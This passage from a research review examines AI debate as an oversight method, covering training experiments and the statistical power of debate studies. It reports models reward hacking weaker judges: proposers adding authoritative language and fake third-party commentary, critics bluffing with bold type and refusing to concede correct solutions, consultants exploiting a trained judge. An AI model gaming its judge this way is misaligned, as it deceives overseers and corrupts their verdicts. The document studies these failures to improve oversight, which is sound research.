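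Human judges were also more accurate with the strongest debater, GPT-4 Turbo choosing from 16 drafts (rated 141), than with either of two weaker ones. The researchers tested the weaker debaters, a version of Claude 2.1 rated 79 and a version of GPT-3.5 rated −60, in a separate batch of 519 human judgments. By the rating formula, GPT-4 Turbo should beat the GPT-3.5 debater 76% of the time. Judges' accuracy was very similar with the two weaker debaters, despite the 139-point gap in their ratings. Khan and colleagues infer that people and models differ in what persuades them.

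These results are encouraging, but the more persuasive debaters differed in much more than style. The choice of underlying model affected the ratings most, and the stronger debaters used more verified quotations and fewer invented ones. Ratings also rose with length when Khan and colleagues ran a small tournament with targets of 100, 200 and 300 words.

### Training through self-play

Choosing among drafts doesn't change the model. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, the researchers instead trained Llama 3 8B on the reading questions with the hidden story. The model first imitated debates by people and by GPT-4. It then learned from pairs of its own speeches for the same side, using a version of direct preference optimisation, which makes a model more likely to produce the preferred text in each pair. A speech's reward was the judge's expected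 confidence in that side at the end of the debate, so training didn't use the correct answers.

The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo that the researchers had trained on human verdicts. The ordinary version agreed with consultants 72% of the time even before the consultants were trained, which would have made consultancy too easy for debate to beat.

Debate training raised the model's win rate against other versions of itself from 31% to 67%. On 433 test questions, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debaters than with the initial ones (p < 10⁻⁶). After consultancy training, the judge believed the consultant in about 50% of sessions, up from 36%, but was no more accurate.

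The researchers also tested two intermediate protocols. In one, the judge assessed a separate consultancy for each answer, and the researchers combined the two results. In the other, the judge read both consultants' speeches together, although neither consultant had seen the other's.

| Protocol | Judge accuracy, averaged over training |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two consultancies, judged separately | 72% |
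| Two consultancies, read together | 75% |
| Debate | 77% |

Seven points of the nine-point gap between consultancy and debate therefore came from having arguments for both answers. The other two could come from the debaters' replies or from their different training. Replies probably contributed little, because the judge was just as accurate after one-turn debates, which had no rebuttals. In this experiment, the opponent seems to have helped mainly by giving the judge opposing arguments to compare.

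Training also changed what the models wrote. The trained debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than the initial ones. The consultants quoted 70% fewer, although this change was barely significant, and 98% of the quoted material in the final consultant's second speech had already appeared in its first. The debaters' win rates with the trained judge correlated at 0.98 with their win rates under an untrained GPT-4o judge. For consultants the correlation was 0.51, which suggests they had learned to exploit the trained judge's particular preferences.

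The researchers argue that a tactic shouldn't make judges more accurate if it works equally well for true and false answers. The rise in accuracy is therefore good evidence that the debaters learned to provide useful information. It doesn't show that they stopped relying on style, because better evidence could outweigh a growing presentation effect, or the effect could cancel out if both sides used the same style.

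### Training on mathematics with a weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and was not trained. It saw only the proposer's solution in the baseline, but also saw a critique in debate. The judge gave eight verdicts each time. The proposer's reward was the share of verdicts that accepted the solution, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. The same model played both roles and learned from both.

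The researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress, except in a separate run where an answer checker replaced the judge. The table shows the trained model's highest accuracy on new problems.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge reading the solution | 72.6% |
| Judge reading the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| Answer checker | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and the answer checker. These figures measure how well the trained model solves problems, so the two-point improvement is different from the debate gains discussed earlier, which are gains in the judge's accuracy.

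The results after the peak matter more, because developers without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and need a method that still works if they train for too long. In the baseline, the proposer's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, which is known as reward hacking. The judge's verdicts also became less correlated with the truth. Under debate, the judge's performance and the proposer's accuracy stayed stable for much longer.

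Much of the baseline's reward hacking involved presentation. The proposer used authoritative language, relied on unproven shortcuts, and added commentary written as if it came from another participant. By 60% of the way through training, almost every solution included such commentary. Although the judge was instructed to ignore persuasive language, its evaluations became more superficial and shrank from 3,000 words to 500. The proposer in debate still took shortcuts, but it didn't develop the same habits.

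Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate had the higher peak accuracy at 99.9%, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

The debate runs also used a learning rate one-quarter as high, and only half of each batch trained the proposer. Slower learning could explain some of the delay in reward hacking, but probably not all of it, because the proposer and critic seem to have stopped improving before training ended. Accuracy under debate levelled off about 40% of the way through training, and after that, later versions of the proposer and critic no longer consistently beat earlier ones.

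### The critic without a word limit

In preliminary experiments, Kenton and colleagues set no limit on the critique's length, and the critic wrote more and more and soon won on almost all problems. They attribute this to the judge's preference for length, although longer critiques can also raise more objections.

A judge that always sides with the critic is right only when the solution is wrong, so its accuracy would be 30% with a proposer who solves 70% of the problems. By comparison, Soumik found that elaborated answers shifted the verdicts of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a stronger relative of this judge, by 12 points. The two tests differ too much to measure how far training enlarged the effect, but they suggest that the effect can be larger than tests with fixed texts find.

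Kenton and colleagues then limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words. They stated the limit in the critic's instructions and reduced the critic's reward in proportion to any excess. Training went similarly under all three limits. In one debate with a 100-word limit, the critic pointed out that the proposer's claimed minimum could not occur, and the judge correctly rejected the solution.

An error that takes several steps to explain might not fit within the limits. The researchers acknowledge that this can keep the critic from explaining subtle errors clearly, even when a longer explanation would help the judge. Truthful critics may need the extra length, because persuading this judge of the truth was difficult. When the researchers used correct answers to train a critic to classify solutions, it learned to do so reasonably well, but when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct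 verdict, it improved only slowly.

The word limits also didn't stop the critic from using other kinds of presentation. With a 150-word limit, it became more aggressive, used bold type and emphatic language, and occasionally dominated the debate, though the proposer's accuracy remained stable. The standard instructions told the critic to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did, but by the end it rarely conceded because objecting earned it more reward.

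Presentation had more influence when the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words. The critic then often bluffed, using bold type and capitals, and easily swayed the judge. Giving the proposer a rebuttal helped, even though the proposer also used bold type, capitals and accusations. The judge again paid more attention to the mathematics, and both its reliability and the proposer's accuracy improved. The rebuttal also added mathematical content, so the improvement may not have come from offsetting the effect of the critic's style.

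### A better proposer with a worse judge

Kenton and colleagues describe a concurrent experiment with a similar design, in which researchers trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on easier mathematics problems. The proposer's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious critiques, and reward hacking got worse.

This combination is possible because training can work as long as right solutions earn more reward than wrong ones, even if the judge's verdicts are inaccurate. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of right solutions and 40% of wrong ones, and a misleading critic lowers these rates to 40% and 10%. Right solutions still earn more, so training still rewards the proposer for improving. But if 75% of the solutions are right, the judge's accuracy falls from 75% to 52.5%. A developer who only wants a better proposer might accept this, but it would be a serious failure for anyone using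 the verdicts to decide which answers to trust.

Kenton and colleagues think the two experiments' results differed partly because the easier problems left little room for improvement. The Qwen model could already solve and judge most of these problems, and Kenton and colleagues believe this is why the other researchers restricted its reasoning.

### Optimising one side at a time

In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment approximated training by selecting among many samples, which takes less compute. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. After reading each exchange, a weaker open model, Qwen3.6-35B, estimated the probability that the solution was right.

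The researchers could then calculate what would happen if the proposer drew *n* solutions at random, with repeats allowed, and kept the one with the highest score. If *k* is a solution's rank among *N*, counting up from the worst, the chance of selecting it is

(*k*/*N*)ⁿ − ((*k* − 1)/*N*)ⁿ.

With 50 solutions, the top-ranked one has a 2% chance of being selected when *n* = 1 and a 33% chance when *n* = 20. The same method can make the critic stronger by favouring critiques that lower the judge's score, so the researchers could optimise each side separately.

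The main test used 28 questions involving programming, visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, and proofs in the formal language Lean. Without a critic, selecting programming solutions by the judge's score raised the judge's approval but lowered the solutions' accuracy. On the puzzles, the same selection raised accuracy by about 20 points. Adding an ordinary critic improved accuracy overall and reduced the overfitting on programming and proofs. Strengthening the critic by choosing from ten critiques made no detectable difference.

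A critic also adds text and computation, so Arcadia Alignment tested a proposer with no critic but a thinking budget as large as the longest debate transcript. Debate still did better on programming and puzzles, but worse on the Lean proofs, where the extra thinking was more useful.

The result for stronger critics is inconclusive because there were too few questions for the method to detect a small benefit. Stronger selection helped on five of the ten programming problems, where the best critiques more often contained a working counterexample. It hurt on another problem, where even the strongest critics couldn't find one. In the published example from that problem, the critique lists several confident objections but no input that makes the program fail. This suggests that selection favours evidence when the critic can find it and persuasive wording when it can't, though a single problem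 is very weak support for this.

Arcadia Alignment found that an ordinary, fixed critic is enough, but in preliminary experiments by Kenton and colleagues, training against a fixed critic did about as well as the baseline or worse. The amount of optimisation may explain the difference. Selection works on one question at a time, so a proposer can't learn from it a trick that works on every question. A proposer can learn such a trick through training, and a fixed critic can't adapt to it.

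### Whether the opponent or the word limit does the work

The best evidence that an opponent restrains presentation comes from the proposer in Kenton's experiment. The word limits didn't apply to its solutions, yet it didn't develop the baseline's habits when it faced a critic. When the judge instead chose the better of two solutions without a critic, reward hacking appeared faster than in the baseline.

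That seems to contradict the self-play experiment, where most of the benefit came from having arguments for both answers. The judge in that experiment couldn't read the story, so the second advocate supplied quotations the judge hadn't seen. But a second solution to a mathematics problem doesn't necessarily show what is wrong with the first.

The critic in the same experiment is the best evidence for the other view, that debate restrains presentation only when the rules restrict style. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them. Khan's debaters had word limits, and Arcadia Alignment told its critics to write at most three paragraphs, so neither result shows what would happen with unlimited text.

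The evidence fits the second view better, but the speaking order may matter as much as the word limit. The critic's presentation got out of control when it spoke last and couldn't be answered. In the two 2024 experiments, both debaters wrote each round simultaneously, so neither had that advantage. A debater may be able to restrain its opponent by replying, but the rules have to restrain whoever speaks last. Nobody has tested this by changing only the speaking order.

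A word limit also addresses only one of a judge's preferences. The 2026 models that Lukassen and colleagues tested already penalised padding, so a critic trained against one of them would probably learn to exploit a different weakness.

These training results may not carry over to tasks without clear answers. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a coding agent whose code should be maintainable as well as pass tests. They expect model judges to have more trouble telling persuasive arguments from sound ones on such tasks.

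None of these experiments measured how much the same judge's verdicts shift when the trained debaters' arguments are rewritten in a plain style. We therefore can't yet use the break-even condition to work out how much of debate's accuracy gain would remain after training, since training could change both the size of the shift and how often it favours the wrong side.

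## How sample size limits the comparison

Most debate gains and presentation shifts measured in people are between 4 and 11 points, and most experiments collected too few judgments to distinguish such small differences. The existing studies can show that debate helped in some settings and that a mixture of rhetoric changed verdicts, but they can't show which kind of rhetoric works best or whether debate weakens the effect of rhetoric. Few of the studies report power calculations, so the sample sizes, powers and detectable effects below are calculated here from the studies' figures unless credited to a study.

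### How many judgments a ten-point gain needs

Power is the probability that a study finds a significant result when there is a true effect of a given size. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that a study would find significant with a stated power, usually 80%. At the usual 5% threshold, an estimate is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% of estimates to reach 1.96 standard errors, the true effect must be 0.84 standard errors larger than that, so the minimum detectable effect is 2.8 standard errors.

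For two separate groups of judges with accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of judgments needed in each group is

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where 7.85 is the square of 2.8 before rounding. Telling 84% from 74%, the result for human debaters in the study by Michael and colleagues, takes about 256 judgments per condition. Telling 80% from 75% takes about 1,090, because halving a difference roughly quadruples the sample it needs. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, includes the same kind of calculation. It cites a finding by Card and colleagues from 2020 that test sets of standard size in language research are too small for many of the effects that papers report as significant.

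The next table applies the formula to the main human studies. The calculation assumes that all judgments are independent, which makes most of the studies look more precise than they are. The row for Parrish and colleagues covers the harder half of their questions.

| Study and comparison | Judgments per condition | Minimum detectable effect | Power if the true gain is 10 points | Power if it is 5 points |
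|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | About 2,200 | 3.8 points | Over 99% | 96% |
| Khan and colleagues, debate and consultancy | About 475 | 6.8 points | 99% | 54% |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, COVID-19 | 448 | 8.9 points | 88% | 35% |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | 154 and 96 | 15.0 points | 46% | 15% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 debaters | 87 and 76 | 17.9 points | 35% | 12% |
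| Carro and colleagues, debate and consultancy | 92 and 80 | 21.3 points | 26% | 10% |

Michael and colleagues had slightly less than an even chance of detecting a real ten-point gain. Their experiment with GPT-4 debaters had only about a one-in-three chance, so its null result is weak evidence against a gain of that size. Only the one-turn reading test could reliably detect a five-point gain, and it found none.

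Carro and colleagues calculated power in advance, but for a different question, which was whether the effect of a judge's prior belief varied between five protocols. They found that 200 people, 20 in each of ten groups, would give 80.9% power to detect a "medium" effect, and they eventually analysed 507. But a medium effect is very large here. If verdicts have a standard deviation of about 50 points, a medium effect means that the accuracy gap between judges with true and false beliefs in a given protocol typically differs by about 25 points from the average gap across protocols. A sample planned to detect differences of that size will usually miss a ten-point difference.

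### Working back from published intervals

Readers can also calculate a study's minimum detectable effect from its published confidence interval. A 95% interval is 3.92 standard errors wide, and the minimum detectable effect is about 0.71 times that width.

The interval for Liu and colleagues' pooled rhetoric result runs from 2.9 to 14.2 points, a width of 11.3. The study could therefore reliably detect a shift as small as about 8 points, slightly less than the 8.6 it found. The interval for verbosity alone is about twice as wide, so that test, which had 72 judges, could reliably detect only shifts of at least 16 or 17 points. It would have needed about 260 judges to reliably detect a shift of 8.6 points.

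The pooled result can be significant even when none of the four manipulations is significant on its own. If every manipulation really shifted verdicts by 8.6 points, each separate test would have about a one-in-three chance of reaching significance, and there would be a 20% chance that none of the four did.

Correcting for multiple tests makes this even more likely. Liu and colleagues used the Holm correction, which multiplies the smallest of four p-values by four, the next by three, and so on. This raised verbosity's p-value from 0.052 to 0.209. With this correction, the chance that all four tests fail is about 50%, even if all four manipulations work equally well.

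### What a non-significant result leaves open

The verbosity estimate of 11.1 points is the largest of the four, and its interval includes both no effect and a shift of 20 points. The p-value is therefore not evidence that people resist verbose arguments. Showing that verbosity has no important effect would require an interval that excludes every important effect. For example, if verbosity had no effect, a study would need about 1,000 judges for an 80% chance of a 95% interval entirely within 5 points of zero.

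In a study by Carro and colleagues, people who read a debate and then answered a question about a different aspect of the same subject were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 57.6% for people who answered the debated question. The study took this similarity as a sign that the benefit of debate transfers to related questions, which is a stronger inference than the data support. The interval for the difference runs from −15.0 to +13.3 points, so most of the 16-point improvement in the main debate group could disappear on a related question without being detected in this comparison.

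### Why small studies overstate the effects they find

A small study can reach significance only with a large estimate. In the verbosity test, the estimate had to be at least 11.4 points. If the true shift were 5 points, the test would show a significant shift towards the verbose side about 14% of the time, and the estimates in those cases would average about 14 points, nearly three times the true shift. This overstatement occurs even when nobody makes a mistake, because it comes from paying attention only to results that pass the threshold.

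This problem also affects the pooled rhetoric result, but less severely. If the true shift were 5 points, significant results from a study of that size would average 7.7 points, and if it were 8.6, they would average 9.4. So the published estimate could well be a few points too high for this reason alone, before allowing for the selection of effective rewrites.

Small samples can also exaggerate the gains from debate. In the human-debater experiment by Michael and colleagues, a gain had to be about ten points to be statistically significant. If the true gain were five points, the significant results would average about 13. The main reason for more confidence in the ten-point gain they found is that Khan and colleagues found the same gain in an experiment where any gain above about five points would have been significant. The COVID-19 experiment also found a similar gain, though its debate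 judges were a selected group.

Both the presentation effects and the accuracy gains from debate may therefore be overstated, and the errors don't necessarily cancel out. The overstatement is probably worse for individual presentation effects, because they were measured on smaller samples.

### Whether debate weakens the effect of style

The most important comparison is an interaction, the difference between how far a style moves verdicts in consultancy and how far it moves them in debate. Researchers would have to measure both effects. If the style moves verdicts by 8.6 points in consultancy and half as much in debate, the interaction is 4.3 points.

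The most favourable calculation goes as follows. Judges are right about 75% of the time, so a single verdict has a variance of 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. In each protocol, one group of *n* judges sees the style on the right side and another group of *n* sees it on the wrong side. Half the difference in their accuracy is the verdict shift, with a variance of 0.1875/(2*n*). Subtracting one protocol's shift from the other's doubles the variance to 0.1875/*n*, so

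*n* = 7.85 × 0.1875 / 0.043² ≈ 796.

Detecting the interaction takes about 3,200 independent judgments across the four conditions, while detecting the 8.6-point shift in one protocol takes only about 200. The interaction needs 16 times as many because the effect is half as large, its estimate combines the noise from two estimated shifts, and there are twice as many groups to fill.

The human experiments by Michael, Khan, Carro, Liu and their colleagues and the COVID-19 study contain about 3,140 judgments in total (for Khan and colleagues, this counts only the main test). Pooling the studies wouldn't help, because none of them applied the same style in both protocols.

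The figure of 3,200 applies if the judgments are independent, the groups are equal in size, accuracy is near 75% in all of them, and the true shifts are exactly 8.6 and 4.3 points. If accuracy is instead close to chance, as it was in the detective-story study, the total rises to about 4,200.

A more serious limitation is that the calculation assumes that the style can change sides in both protocols. This is possible if the judge reads two consultants' texts together, as in one of the self-play experiments. But an ordinary consultancy has only one advocate, who either uses the style or doesn't. Comparing those two conditions measures the shift only once instead of twice, so the estimate is noisier and the total rises to about 8,000 judgments. Showing that debate removes the shift completely would take about 2,000 judgments, while showing that it removes only a quarter of the shift would take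 about 32,000.

### Repeated judges, few questions and shared transcripts

All these totals refer to independent judgments, and most debate experiments have fewer of those than the number of judgments they report. This is because the same person may judge many debates, several debates may concern the same question or story, and several people may read the same transcript.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains how to correct for such clusters in AI evaluations. If *s*<sub>*ic*</sub> is the score on item *i* in cluster *c*, *s̄* is the average score and *n* is the number of items, then

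SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/*n*²) × Σ (*s*<sub>*ic*</sub> − *s̄*)(*s*<sub>*jc*</sub> − *s̄*),

where the sum covers every ordered pair of different items in the same cluster. When scores in a cluster tend to be high or low together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. The answers therefore carried about as much information as a ninth as many independent ones. On RACE-H, another reading test, the ratio was only 1.10, so the size of the problem has to be measured each time.

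When clusters are equal in size, the variance simplifies to 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ times what it would be with independent judgments, where *m* is the number of judgments per cluster and ρ is the correlation between judgments in the same cluster. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) reports an experiment in which models edited code. The researchers ran each of 36 tasks 13 times per model, and the factor ranged from 2.4 to 12.4. Their original power calculation had treated the runs as independent, so it no longer applied. They concluded that more tasks would have raised the power but more repeats would not.

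In the main experiment by Khan and colleagues, 21 people judged about 23 debates each. If verdicts by the same person had a correlation of 0.05, the 475 or so debates would estimate accuracy about as precisely as 230 independent ones. The loss of precision is smaller for the gain from debate, because the same people and questions appear in both protocols, and subtracting one protocol's accuracy from the other's largely removes the effect of a judge's general skill.

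Measuring the same people twice can make a study more precise than its size suggests. Carro and colleagues compared the same 92 people before and after a debate, which gives a standard error of 4.9 points for the change. With two separate groups of 92, the standard error would have been 7.3 points, and each group would have needed more than twice as many people to reduce it to 4.9.

Pairing and balance don't help if the effect itself varies between transcripts or stories. Liu and colleagues planned for five judges to share each manipulated transcript, and they used only four stories. If the effect has a standard deviation of 8 points between stories, as supposed earlier, the average shift would have a standard error of at least 4 points, however many people took part. The study could not then reliably detect an average shift below about 11 points for stories in general.

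*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes an alternative to Miller's correction, a model with a random intercept for each cluster. The intercepts would let stories differ in difficulty, but the model would also need to let the effect of rhetoric differ between stories, and four stories are too few to estimate how much that effect varies.

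### Paired tasks and multiple tests with model judges

Experiments with model judges can easily collect thousands of verdicts, so they are usually limited by the number of tasks rather than the number of verdicts. Elasky and colleagues handle this limit better than most. To compare debate with consultancy, they resampled their tasks with replacement 10,000 times and recalculated both macro-F1 scores on each sample. The spread of the differences between the two scores gives the confidence interval. This method, a paired bootstrap, keeps the two verdicts on each task together, so variation in difficulty between tasks partly cancels out.

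They report about 30 comparisons and don't correct for all of them at once. The three significant gains remain significant after a Holm correction across the five main comparisons.

They also calculated how large a gain the two null results could have missed. The minimum detectable effects were about 0.033 in macro-F1 for the gpt-oss models and 0.046 for the weaker Qwen pair. Elasky and colleagues therefore interpret the results as showing no gain larger than about 0.03 to 0.05, without claiming that the gain is zero. This is a sensible reading, but the confidence intervals, with upper ends of 0.037 and 0.031, are more direct evidence because they give the range of gains compatible with the data collected. A minimum detectable effect is only the size of gain a study was likely to find.

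The results on logic puzzles look less secure under the same calculation. With only 120 puzzles, the intervals imply minimum detectable effects of about 0.12 for the Gemini pair and 0.14 for the Claude pair, close to the estimated gains of 0.140 and 0.157. Both gains are clearly above zero, but a repeat with more puzzles could easily find smaller gains.

### Separating trivial effects from important ones

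Large samples create the opposite problem, because even a trivial effect can be statistically significant. In their 2026 audit of model judges, Lukassen and colleagues therefore set a margin for the smallest effect they considered important, which was five changed verdicts per 100 beyond those that chance would change. They call a judge biased if the whole 95% interval lies above the margin, unbiased if the whole interval lies below it, and unclear if the interval includes it.

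The eight typed decision models had a statistically significant reaction in 81 of 88 tests, but only 43 counted as bias under the rule. That total rises to 65 with a margin of two verdicts and falls to 30 with a margin of ten. Any margin is a judgment call, so it is useful that Lukassen and colleagues published counts for all three margins.

Their padding tests show how the rule works:

| Judge and test | Excess verdict changes per 100 | 95% interval | Significant | Result with a margin of 5 |
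|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, clearer answer padded | 14 | 11 to 17 | Yes | Biased |
| GPT-4o, clearer answer padded | 4 | 2 to 6 | Yes | Unclear |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, less clear answer padded | 1 | 0 to 3 | Yes | Not biased |

For debate, the margin should depend on the size of the accuracy gain. If debate makes people ten points more accurate, a shift below 2 points hardly matters, but a shift of 5 points could erase up to half the gain. With a margin of 5 points, even the pooled rhetoric result of Liu and colleagues is unclear, because its interval extends down to 2.9 points. The result is good evidence that rhetoric moved verdicts, but not that it moved them far enough to matter here.

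### A study that would settle the question

The study needs many questions as well as many judges. Suppose the difference between the style's effects in debate and consultancy varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 8 points. With 27 questions or fewer, no number of judges would give 80% power to detect a 4.3-point interaction. With 50 questions, the study would need more than twice the earlier total of 8,000 judgments, and with 200 it would need about 16% more than that total. The reading tests could supply 200 questions, since Parrish and colleagues used 1,472.

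Researchers would write plain debates and consultancies for each question, then rewrite one advocate's text in a more persuasive style without changing its evidence or claims. The opponent in each debate would reply to the rewritten text. Researchers would keep every rewrite that preserved the content, whether or not it swayed a model judge. Each question would have several transcripts, and the two sides would take turns speaking first.

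| Condition | Judgments |
|---|---|
| Debate, style on the right side only | 2,300 |
| Debate, style on the wrong side only | 2,300 |
| Debate, both sides plain | 1,100 |
| Consultancy, consultant uses the style | 2,300 |
| Consultancy, consultant is plain | 2,300 |

The consultant would argue for the wrong answer half the time. Each person would judge one session, so the study would need 10,300 people. At the $4.50 that Liu and colleagues paid for a 15-minute session, this would cost about $46,000 before bonuses and platform fees, which is expensive for a study of this kind but feasible. The study would cover only one style, so the most useful choice would be one that people can't easily dismiss, such as confident wording compared with honest hedges.

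The five conditions would answer three questions. Comparing the plain conditions would show whether debate helps, and could detect a gain of about 4.5 points. Comparing the style's effect in debate and consultancy would show whether debate halves it. The third comparison would be between debates in which only the wrong side uses the style and consultancies in which only consultants defending wrong answers use it. It would directly test whether debate keeps its advantage when dishonest advocates write more persuasively, and could detect a difference of about 4 points.

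Model judges could read the same transcripts at little cost, so researchers could test many more styles. Asking a model for several verdicts on each question would make the estimate more precise, but the gain is limited. In one of Miller's examples, two answers per question reduce the variance by a third, but even an unlimited number can't reduce it by more than two-thirds. Reducing it further requires more questions. Using the probability that a model assigns to each answer gives the same benefit without repeated runs, if the model answers without reasoning first.

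The researchers should choose the margin before collecting any data. With a margin of 3 points, for example, they would conclude that debate keeps a useful advantage only if the whole interval for that last comparison lay above 3, and that it doesn't if the whole interval lay below 3. The true advantage would have to be about 7 points to give them an 80% chance of concluding that debate keeps a useful advantage.
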